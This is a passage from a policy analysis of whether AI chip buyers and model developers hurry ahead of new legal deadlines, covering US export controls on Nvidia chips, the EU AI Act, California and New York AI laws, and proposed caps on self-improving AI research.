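A second rule was pending at the same time, and DeepSeek is less relevant to it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with easier terms for close allies. Companies had 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply. Buyers in India therefore had four months to order freely. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not, because the October 2023 rule already required licenses for exports there, as Nvidia had told investors at the time. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

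Nvidia's quarter from January 27 to April 27 falls entirely inside that window. The table compares it with an average quarter of the previous fiscal year, by the location of customers' headquarters.

| Headquarters | Average quarter, previous year | February–April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $19.4 billion | $25.7 billion | +33% |
| Taiwan | $5.9 billion | $7.6 billion | +30% |
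| China | $6.3 billion | $9.7 billion | +54% |
| Everywhere else | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | −2% |

Customers in the rest of the world bought no more than usual, and they bought about the same amount in the following three quarters, after the threat had gone. Revenue billed to Singapore more than doubled from a year earlier, to $9.0 billion, but more than 99% of the restricted data-center chips in that figure were for US-based customers, who use Singapore to receive invoices.

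This is weak evidence that nobody rushed. If an American cloud company hurried chips to a data center in Malaysia, the sale would appear in the first row. The last row also combines close allies, which had less to fear, with countries the rule would have restricted. Nvidia couldn't make enough of its newest chips to meet demand, so a late order might not have arrived in time.

Buyers may have doubted that the rule would survive, because a new president took office within a week of its publication. A company that spent heavily to beat the deadline would have gained nothing, as with California's SB 1047, which was vetoed.

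### Licenses and tariffs in 2026

US policy has since shifted toward allowing some sales. In February 2026 the government began licensing small shipments of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to particular Chinese customers. Each chip must first enter the United States for inspection, which incurs a 25% tariff. By late April Nvidia had earned nothing under these licenses and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had begun allowing sales of older chips to China. In its forecast that November, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

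These terms give buyers no obvious deadline to buy before. A company that expects Washington to loosen the rules further, or Beijing to relent, has a reason to wait. Expected rule changes may therefore reduce current purchases rather than bring them forward.

A rush like that of 2025 would also be harder to spot now. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for August to October 2026, up by a fifth, or about $19 billion, from the quarter before. That increase is larger than the total value of the H20 orders that The Information reported. To detect a rush of that size, a monitor would need sales broken down by buyer or type of chip, not just total chip sales.

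### What carries over to a rule on training or release

The Chinese buyers had much more at stake than a developer facing a new reporting duty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip costs $12,000 and brings its owner $20,000 over its life. A buyer that misses the deadline loses the $8,000 difference. If buying a year early costs $4,200 in interest and aging, buying up to almost two years early would still be worthwhile, which shows why a company might stockpile a year's supply. A reporting duty that costs little to meet would bring a launch forward by only a day or two.

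Stockpiled chips also remain useful after controls take effect. In 2025, about a year and a half after the October 2023 cutoff, many large Chinese AI models still relied for training on H100s and H800s that companies had bought before the earlier controls, the engineer told Nikkei Asia. The controls applied to sales, so Chinese companies could keep using chips they already had.

Unlike export controls, a domestic rule on training would apply to what a developer does with its chips, including those it bought years ago, so stockpiling would offer no protection. The developer would have to finish the training run before the deadline, and a shortage of chips or data-center space might prevent that. A strict cap on training could even reduce chip purchases, because each chip would be worth less to its owner. Stockpiling would make sense mainly if the rule limited purchases, for example by requiring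 a license to buy more than a certain number of chips.

A model release is easier to rush than any of these chip purchases. Huawei needed TSMC to make its chips, and the Chinese internet companies needed Nvidia to ship theirs. The US government could stop both by giving the supplier orders, and in 2023 cutting the notice to six days was enough. A developer with a finished model could launch it in an afternoon without a supplier's help, so a government that wanted to prevent the launch by shortening the notice would have to give almost none.

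## Were AI models released early to avoid new legal duties?

There is little sign so far that developers released models early to avoid a new law. Launches did not cluster before the new duties began under either the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic released major models in the week after the EU's date, although launching a few days earlier could have given them two more years to comply. Companies instead published the required documents late, kept some products out of Europe and asked governments to postpone the rules.

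### What an early launch would have saved in Europe

General-purpose models launched in the EU before August 2, 2025 got two extra years to meet duties that apply to newer models from launch. According to the European Commission, a developer must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

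The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so the extra two years were worth less to a developer that would have ignored the rules for the first year anyway. Suppose complying costs $2 million a year for each model (an invented figure). The extra time would then save $4 million per model for a developer that would have complied from the start, and $2 million for one that would have waited until it could be fined.

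| Developer's plans for a model launched after the date | Saving from launching before it |
|---|---|
| Comply from launch and keep the model in use until August 2027 | $4 million |
| Comply only once fines are possible | $2 million |
| Comply only once fines are possible, but retire the model first | $0 |

If bringing a launch forward costs $10 million a month, as in the earlier timing example, a $4 million saving would justify moving it by up to 12 days, and a $2 million saving by up to six. Developers who ignored the rules in the first year took some risk even without fines. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warned that private parties might sue over models launched after August 2.

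### When a new version counts as an old model

Developers keep changing a model after launch, so the extra time is worth more if it also covers later versions. On July 1, 2025, Simmons & Simmons complained that it was unclear whether it did. The European Commission answered on July 18, about two weeks before the cutoff date, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

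The Commission counts a model's life from its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it its general abilities. Any later change, before or after launch, produces another version of the same model, unless the developer does another large pre-training run, which creates a new model. If a model was on the market before August 2, 2025, its extra time applies to every version of it.

Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for its own version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, the limit is 10^25. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), earlier drafts applied the same limit to the original developer, but the final guidelines do not. The original developer can therefore apparently use more compute on later training than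 on pre-training and still keep the extra time.

This let developers beat the deadline easily by launching a rough version in July and improving it afterward. Open Future, a European think tank, warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers might present new versions as mere updates to prolong their grace period. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The guidelines also came too late for developers to start new models in response, so developers could have rushed out only models that were nearly finished.

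OpenAI does not seem to have used this route for GPT-5.2, which it launched in December 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one.

### Launches before and after August 2, 2025

The research group Epoch AI scores models on a capabilities index and lists their release dates. The table counts models from the group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that score above 100, which leaves out the weakest. In the last column, models that one developer released on the same day count as one launch.

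| Four weeks from | Models | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| June 7 | 3 | 2 |
| July 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **August 2 (duties begin)** | 6 | 4 |
| August 30 | 2 | 2 |
| September 27 | 4 | 4 |

Developers released more models in the four weeks after the date than in the four weeks before it, and the number of launches was the same in both periods. A rush would have raised the July counts and lowered the August counts. The July models were xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. In August, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out on the 5th, three sizes of GPT-5 on the 7th and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the 21st.

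These numbers are too small to rule out one or two early launches. The same list has 55 models for 2025, or about four every four weeks, but 13 came out in April, when no comparable legal date was near. A count alone therefore can't distinguish a small rush from normal variation.

Release dates can also be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal deadline. One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated April 9 in this list and March 31 in another table from Epoch AI. Some models reach Europe later than other markets, and the exemption depends on the European date.

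The count also leaves out most small developers, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that advanced the state of the art or became widely used. A small company with no compliance staff may have had more reason to hurry than OpenAI. Simmons & Simmons thought there were probably thousands of modified models in the EU, and a rush to release those would not appear in the table.

The launches just after the date are more informative than the totals. In the timing model, launches planned for the first days after a deadline are the easiest to bring forward, so they should move first. OpenAI needed to launch gpt-oss only four days earlier and GPT-5 six days earlier to have them on the market by August 1, but it didn't. Either OpenAI didn't think the extra time was worth rushing for a few days, or the models weren't ready.

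Anthropic may have had less to gain from releasing early. If it built Claude Opus 4.1 on the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May, the Commission's guidelines would give the new version until 2027 to comply, even if it launched in August.

Alibaba probably did not time the release of Qwen3-Coder around the EU's documentation requirements, although Epoch AI dates it to July 31, close to the deadline. A year later, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin could find a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

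### Late documents instead of early launches

Developers who launched models after August 2, 2025 had to publish the training-data summary by launch day, but the largest ones didn't. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models with only brief descriptions of their data, even though all three had signed a code of practice that included the duty. Open Future suspected that they were delaying until the Commission could impose fines.

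As late as the spring, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no training data summaries from the leading developers (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). Yet smaller teams, including Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, had already published good ones.

OpenAI's summaries then appeared just before enforcement began on August 2, 2026.

| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary | Delay |
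|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | July 30, 2026 | 231 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | July 29, 2026 | 97 days |

The dates for the second model come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Both files are marked as first versions, so OpenAI probably had not published earlier ones. On July 31, the company also posted a statement on its compliance, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026).

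The AI Accountability Lab reported that many other developers had also published summaries by the time enforcement began. It had found 39 by August 7 and judged another 20 missing. The lab's later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 as found and 46 as missing. More than a third of the required summaries were therefore missing, including those for gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 is on neither list. Earlier in 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

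Companies rushed to publish documents, not to launch models, before fines became possible in Europe. This helps explain why launch dates did not move in 2025. A company gains little by launching a week early if it expects no penalty for publishing its documents a year late. The start of fines on August 2, 2026 gave companies no reason to launch early either, because models launched just before that date had the same duties as models launched just after it.

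### California's two laws of January 1, 2026

Developers had about three months' notice of California's SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires developers to publish a report before launching a new frontier model or a modified version of an old one. A developer that launched a model in December 2025 could therefore skip the report until it launched a modified version.

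Few models seem to have been released early to avoid new legal duties. Epoch AI's list has two models for the four weeks before January 1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with five for the four weeks before that. But the list's latest entry is from December 17, so it may miss launches from the last days of the year.

The November models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The other two came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. Developers could in principle have released the November models early to avoid a January report, but they would not normally need to launch in mid-November to do so.

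Another California law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and it applies to systems released since January 2022, so launching in December could not avoid the duty. xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). A successful lawsuit would free xAI from the duty for all its models, whereas launching early under an ordinary exemption for models already released protects only the model launched.

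### Four extra months to mark AI content

A different set of AI Act duties began on August 2, 2026. Providers of chatbots must make clear that users are dealing with AI, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A company could therefore put off marking for four months by launching its system before August 2.

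The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the cut-off. Companies following the negotiations could have expected some extra time, but they had little time to act once the terms were law.

Counting new models would be a poor test because the duty applies to systems, meaning the products people use. A company could launch an image generator on August 1 using a model that had been available for a year. A proper test would count launches of apps and online services, but Epoch AI's model database doesn't track their launch dates.

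Large developers probably had little to gain from releasing early. According to OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance, the company already embeds marks in images and audio, and business customers can switch on marking for text. Once a developer has built such a tool, adding it to another product should cost much less than rushing the launch. A small company without a marking tool had more to gain.

### New York's deadline on January 1, 2027

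The New York RAISE Act, which takes effect in less than four weeks as of early December 2026, is a current test of whether developers release models early to avoid new duties. Its exemption for models already released covers only the launch report. The other main duties apply to developers however old their models are. Developers must report serious incidents, and those that are large enough must also publish a safety framework.

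Even the requirement to publish a report at launch gives companies almost no reason to hurry, because New York copied it from California. Both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that launches in California must already publish a report under that state's law, whether it releases the model on December 30 or January 13. In New York, it can meet the requirement with a system card, the technical document that major developers usually publish with a new model.

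New York adds some duties, but a developer can't avoid any of them by launching a model in December. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and renew it every two years, and a new state office can write further rules.

The penalties are also modest for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". By comparison, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Trump administration wants federal legislation to replace the state laws, which gives developers another reason not to spend much on releasing models before New York's law takes effect.

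Google's launches in autumn 2026 might look like a rush. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. The release came 44 days before the New York law takes effect.

Competition explains the cluster at least as well. The top position on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A rival may therefore overtake a developer that waits two months. Google had also released models this quickly before. Epoch AI's list has four versions of Gemini 2.5 within six weeks in 2025, on April 9, April 17, May 6 and May 20. Some of those were updates, so the comparison with the Gemini 4 models is rough.

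A few more weeks of data would help show whether developers are hurrying to beat the New York date. If they are, there should be launches in late December and few in January. Few launches in January alone would be weak evidence, because holidays and product schedules also affect launches.

### Keeping models out of Europe

Some companies have responded to European rules by launching later in the EU or not at all. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its main dispute was over data protection rather than the AI Act. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, but in the EU only at the end of February 2025.

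According to Clifford Chance, a developer can normally avoid legal duties under the AI Act by clearly forbidding use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the duties instead.

The Commission seems to have worried more about late launches than early ones. In its July 2025 guidelines, it promised to give particular consideration to companies launching their first model with systemic risk, so they could release it on time. It also offered to work closely with companies that had signed the code of practice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. The law still applied to Meta, and the Commission warned that companies outside the code might get more requests for information.

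Withholding models from Europe can be mistaken for releasing them early. If companies stopped launching models in Europe after August 2025, European launches would fall, just as they would after a rush to release before that date. Worldwide release dates would not show which had happened.

### Asking for the date to move

Companies can also try to change the deadline. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act. According to Simmons & Simmons, national governments and EU institutions were already discussing a delay for general-purpose models. The EU kept the August date for those models but later postponed other parts of the Act.

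The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025. During the negotiations, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz supported lighter rules for industrial AI, and the manufacturer Siemens called for an end to "double regulation" (IAPP, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026, which critics saw as Europe "caving in to Big Tech" (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026).

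The final law moved the start date for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Successful lobbying helps companies more than a single early launch because it gives every affected company another 16 months. A company that rushed out a hiring system in July 2026 to beat the old date would have done so unnecessarily, because that date no longer applied.

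The delay also sets a new deadline for companies that want the exemption for high-risk systems already in service. If lawmakers moved the exemption's cut-off along with the start date, that deadline is now December 2027. It would be a better test of early release than the general-purpose deadline, because the exemption is open-ended and the duties are heavier.

### Why documents give little reason to hurry

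For a large developer, publishing a training-data summary will usually be easier than changing a launch date to avoid the requirement. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is seven pages long. Writing one takes some work, especially if the records are poor, but changing a launch date affects engineers, safety testers, marketers and customers.

An exemption for one model also saves only the costs specific to that model. For example, the Commission allows a developer to use one copyright policy for all its models. Suppose, with invented figures, that setting up policies and staff costs $5 million, and preparing the documents for each model costs $200,000. A developer that plans to keep releasing models will have to spend the $5 million anyway. An early launch saves it only $200,000, which at $10 million a month would justify moving the launch by about 14 hours.

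In Europe, releasing a model early may only delay the duty to document it. If an older model is still on the market in August 2027, its developer must produce the documents then. Some of the people who trained it may have left by that time. The Commission has eased this problem by letting developers explain why information about old training data is missing.

A developer may also want to release early to keep its training data secret, since a summary of the data could help copyright holders sue or show competitors where the data came from. But it can also protect its secrets by disclosing less. Developers are supposed to use the EU's template to list the most important websites from which they collected data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 instead gives categories, such as academic repositories and government resources. The AI Accountability Lab graded the summary C+ for transparency and D+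 for usefulness. If regulators accept such summaries, a developer can keep most of its secrets without changing a launch date.

Duties to test models and reduce their risks are different because they can delay a launch by weeks. The EU imposes both on models with systemic risk, so developers of those models had the strongest reason to release them before the duties began in August 2025. But major developers already tested their models before release, and the Commission did not require them to wait for its approval. A law that required approval before launch would give developers a much stronger reason to launch before it took effect.

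## Could training and internal use be hurried before a limit on AI development?

Developers could hurry internal use and small experiments before a limit on AI development, but they could do much less to hurry a large training run. Earlier AI laws mostly required documentation. The proposals of late 2026 give developers more reason to hurry because they would restrict how much research a company may do and how soon it may use its own models. None of them is law yet, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced delays in 2026, which is the opposite of hurrying.

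### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, on December 7, 2026. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The most detailed account of the bill comes from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that supports it and has advised one of its co-sponsors.

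The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From April 1, 2027, they would face two limits:

- **A compute cap.** A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier AI research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A waiting period.** For a set time after a developer last changed a frontier model's weights (its parameters), it could only train the model further, test it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to how it designs and trains frontier models.

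The bill leaves both numbers blank. Focal News reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, so each review could create a new deadline. From July 2027, the office could also restrict the rate of progress in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks these powers might extend to absolute limits on capability.

### Moving experiments ahead of a compute cap

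Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute a month and uses 60 of them for research, and the cap is 40%. From April it would lose 20 units of research a month, or 240 a year. It could make up some of this beforehand by moving chips from customers to research. If it raised research to 70 units a month from January to March, it would gain 30 units, enough to offset six weeks of the loss. Even if it turned away every customer for those three months, it would gain only 120 units, enough to offset six months.

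Small experiments are the easiest research to bring forward, because a developer can run many of them at once and start them within days. But some depend on the results of others, which limits how many a company can usefully run early. A large training run is harder to bring forward because it needs a finished design and prepared data. If it is still running on April 1, its remaining computation counts toward the cap.

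A developer could also comply with a cap on the share of compute used for research without doing less research. The developer in the example could keep its 60 units by expanding its total compute to 150 and using the extra 50 to serve customers. The cap might therefore encourage developers to buy chips, although they would have to find customers for the extra capacity, perhaps by lowering their prices.

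### Finishing a model ahead of a waiting period

The waiting period gives developers a reason to finish a model early and use it for research before April 1. Lifland and colleagues describe a wait that starts when the weights last changed, even if that was before the law took effect, so a model finished in March would not be exempt. The table shows the effects of a 90-day wait.

| Model finished | Days of research use before April 1 | Period when research use is barred |
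|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 90 | None |
| February 15 | 45 | April 1 to May 16 |
| March 15 | 17 | April 1 to June 13 |
| April 15 | 0 | April 15 to July 14 |

A developer that finished on March 15 instead of April 15 could use the model freely from June 13 instead of July 14, a gain of 31 days. It would gain those 31 days even without the law, but the law adds the 17 days of use before April 1. The extra reward for finishing early is therefore one day of use for each day the model is ready before the deadline, up to the length of the wait.

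This reward is small for a model due in late March, but it could be large for one that a developer can finish by January. It also depends on how long a wait legislators choose. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested perhaps nine months. With a wait that long, a developer would have needed to finish its model by July 1, 2026 to avoid any interruption.

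Under SB 27, each update to a model would restart the waiting period, though the developer could keep using the earlier version for research if it kept an unchanged copy. In Europe, by contrast, a developer could launch a rough version before the August 2025 date and keep its extra time while improving it.

A developer might also stockpile a new model's output by running it heavily in March to produce code, experimental designs and training data for use after April 1. Whether this would be legal depends on how a court read the ban on using a model's output, and Lifland and colleagues consider the definition of the waiting period somewhat vague.

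In Qi's model, a mandatory wait delays the firm's income. The bill gives developers no comparable reason to launch early, because they could still serve a new model to customers during the wait.

### Loopholes and doubts about the date

A developer has less reason to rush before a rule takes effect if it can get around the rule afterward. Lifland and colleagues identify several ways to get around SB 27. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt from the waiting period, and better training methods may soon make a new model below that threshold stronger than the older, larger models that the rule allows. Startups could also use a developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer.

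Enforcement would also start slowly. Developers would choose how to count operations, and independent verification of their compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The possible fines are larger than New York's, at up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill leaves that percentage blank too.

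The $1 billion threshold could even give a smaller developer a reason to slow down. Suppose a company spent $960 million on covered research in the 12 months to the end of March. Another $50 million of rushed experiments would take its total to $1.01 billion and bring it under the law.

The April date may not hold either. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, which leaves less than three months to pass the bill by then. California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

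Because the date is so uncertain, a developer may do best to wait until the bill passes and then hurry its experiments. It could not do this with a training run that takes months.

### Proposals without a date

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a similar idea a week before SB 27. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation with five elements, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

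Any change to a model's weights would restart the waiting period under California's SB 27, while Amodei's would apply only after a significant jump in capability. Developers might respond to Amodei's rule by making many small improvements that each fall below that threshold. They could do that at any time, so they would have less need to finish a large improvement before the rule began.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders want AI labs to agree on the limits. The proposal mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress.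 Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

A capability limit that exempts existing models could cause a larger rush than a waiting period would. Suppose the limit is a score of 100 on some test, and a developer at 95 expects to reach 102 a month after the rule starts. If it can reach 102 before the rule starts, it keeps a model that its rivals are not allowed to build. If the limit instead applies to every model in use, the developer gains nothing by crossing it early, because it would still need the required safeguards and might have to withdraw the model until it had them.

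Nobody has settled on the test for a limit, so a developer that rushed to pass one measure might find that the final rule used another. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are sharing data on how fast their models improve but disagree about how to measure it and when to slow down.

Other proposals would require outside checks. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators can inspect a company's older models as well as its new ones, so finishing a model before they arrive would not necessarily avoid scrutiny. Amodei's own plan goes further and would let the government block releases and internal use that present an unacceptable risk.

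A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced AI systems. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). California lawmakers have also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026).

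An upcoming pause would give developers a reason to finish work before it begins, but could also discourage them from starting long projects. If a training run takes three months and the pause begins on April 1, a run that starts at the beginning of February will be about two-thirds complete when the pause begins. The developer would do better to plan a smaller run that it can finish, or spend the time on experiments.

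| Proposal | What a developer could do early | Would that escape the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27's compute cap | Run more experiments | Only for work done before April |
| SB 27's waiting period | Finish a model and use it for research | Fully if the wait has ended by April 1, otherwise only until April 1 |
| Amodei's waiting period | The same | Depends on how the law treats existing models |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Cross a threshold | Only if existing models are exempt |
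| Approval before deployment | Launch the model | Only if launched models are exempt |
| Pause on development | Finish a training run | Yes, unless the pause also limits use |

### What could move in one, three and twelve months

With a month's notice, a developer could start using a finished model throughout the company, bring forward experiments, and move chips from serving customers to research. It could also launch a finished model or cut its testing short. But a training run with several months left would still miss the deadline.

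Three months might be enough to finish a run that is already under way. In an invented example, a developer has 50,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that speed. Together they perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day, so a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations takes 87 days. Adding 12,500 chips from the start would cut this to 69 days, if the larger cluster ran as efficiently. Adding them when 30 days remained would save only six days. The developer could instead stop before the last tenth of the run, which would save nine days but produce a somewhat weaker model.

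A company could also begin training before its safety work is ready. Amodei reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A company that skipped that preparation could presumably start about six weeks sooner, which is more time than it would save in the example by adding a quarter more chips. The most tempting way to rush could therefore also be the most dangerous. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment at the start of training, but a developer that began before the law took effect might not need one.

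New chips are unlikely to help much within three months. Developers who want to buy before the limit takes effect need a supplier with spare stock, and the Chinese companies that rushed to order H20s in 2025 received only a fraction of what they ordered. A developer could rent capacity from a cloud company instead, but only if the chips were idle or another customer gave them up.

A year is long enough to plan and finish a new training run, or to speed up work on some data centers already under construction, for example by paying for overtime. But a large new data center usually takes more than a year to build, and connecting it to enough electricity can take longer still. A developer that heard of SB 27 in December 2026 could not build one by April.

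| Notice | What a developer could hurry | What it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Internal use, experiments, launches of finished models | A training run with months to go |
| 3 months | A run already under way, or a small new one | Delivery of many extra chips |
| 12 months | A complete large run, data centers nearly built | A large data center planned from scratch |

### More research from the same chips

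When the supply of chips is fixed, developers can do more research only if somebody else does less computing. Suppose there are 100 units of rentable compute, of which AI developers use 60 and other customers use 40. If developers want six more units before a deadline, the other customers have to give up 15% of theirs. If those customers cut their use by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, rental prices would have to rise by about 30%, while total computing would stay the same.

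The largest developers own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts, so much of the shift toward training and internal use would take place inside each company. A developer could free up chips by slowing down its service, limiting how much customers may use it, or raising its prices. It might start with the chips that serve free users. Taking more would mean turning away customers who pay well, so each additional unit of research would cost more in lost revenue than the last.

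Safety research could lose chips too. To prevent this, Lifland and colleagues proposed in August that developers might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Developers would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from disguising other research as safety work. But a limit this strict would give developers a strong reason to do as much research as possible before it started.

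How much a developer gains by hurrying depends on which activity it brings forward. Lifland estimates how much various delays would slow the arrival of an AI that could fully automate AI research, and of one that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
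| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to each small improvement. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this may be slightly too low.

If the same held in reverse, starting one training run six weeks early would bring dangerous capabilities forward by only a few days. Using a strong new model for research a few weeks earlier might matter more. But the estimates for waiting periods assume a delay after every model for years. A rush before a deadline would happen once, so its effect should be much smaller than those in the table.

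### Developers that slowed down

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had been involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an upcoming model called Astra showed signs of reaching OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents stronger security, monitoring and alignment research as OpenAI's response.

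News reports describe the slowdown differently. On August 8, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release. Ten days later, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described a broader pause in frontier training and a shift of resources toward safety. Chips taken off one project can be used for another, so neither report shows how much OpenAI's total research fell.

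*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as a precaution and wrote that the company would wait longer if necessary. No incident had prompted it. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research on improving future models.

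Delaying the run until January is the opposite of what a company would do to beat SB 27's waiting period. If the run takes three months, it will finish in April, too late to use the model for research before the limit begins. Starting in mid-November would have allowed about six weeks of use. But Anthropic disclosed the delay on November 30, a week before Becker introduced the bill, so the delay can't show how the company would respond to SB 27. It does show that general talk of future limits had not made Anthropic rush that run.

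Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both decisions also have less flattering possible explanations. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, and a reputation for caution might appeal to investors or lawmakers. Its 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to consider, so it might help establish a milder standard. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement. Investors apparently didn't think the delay would cost much, although other news could have affected the price.

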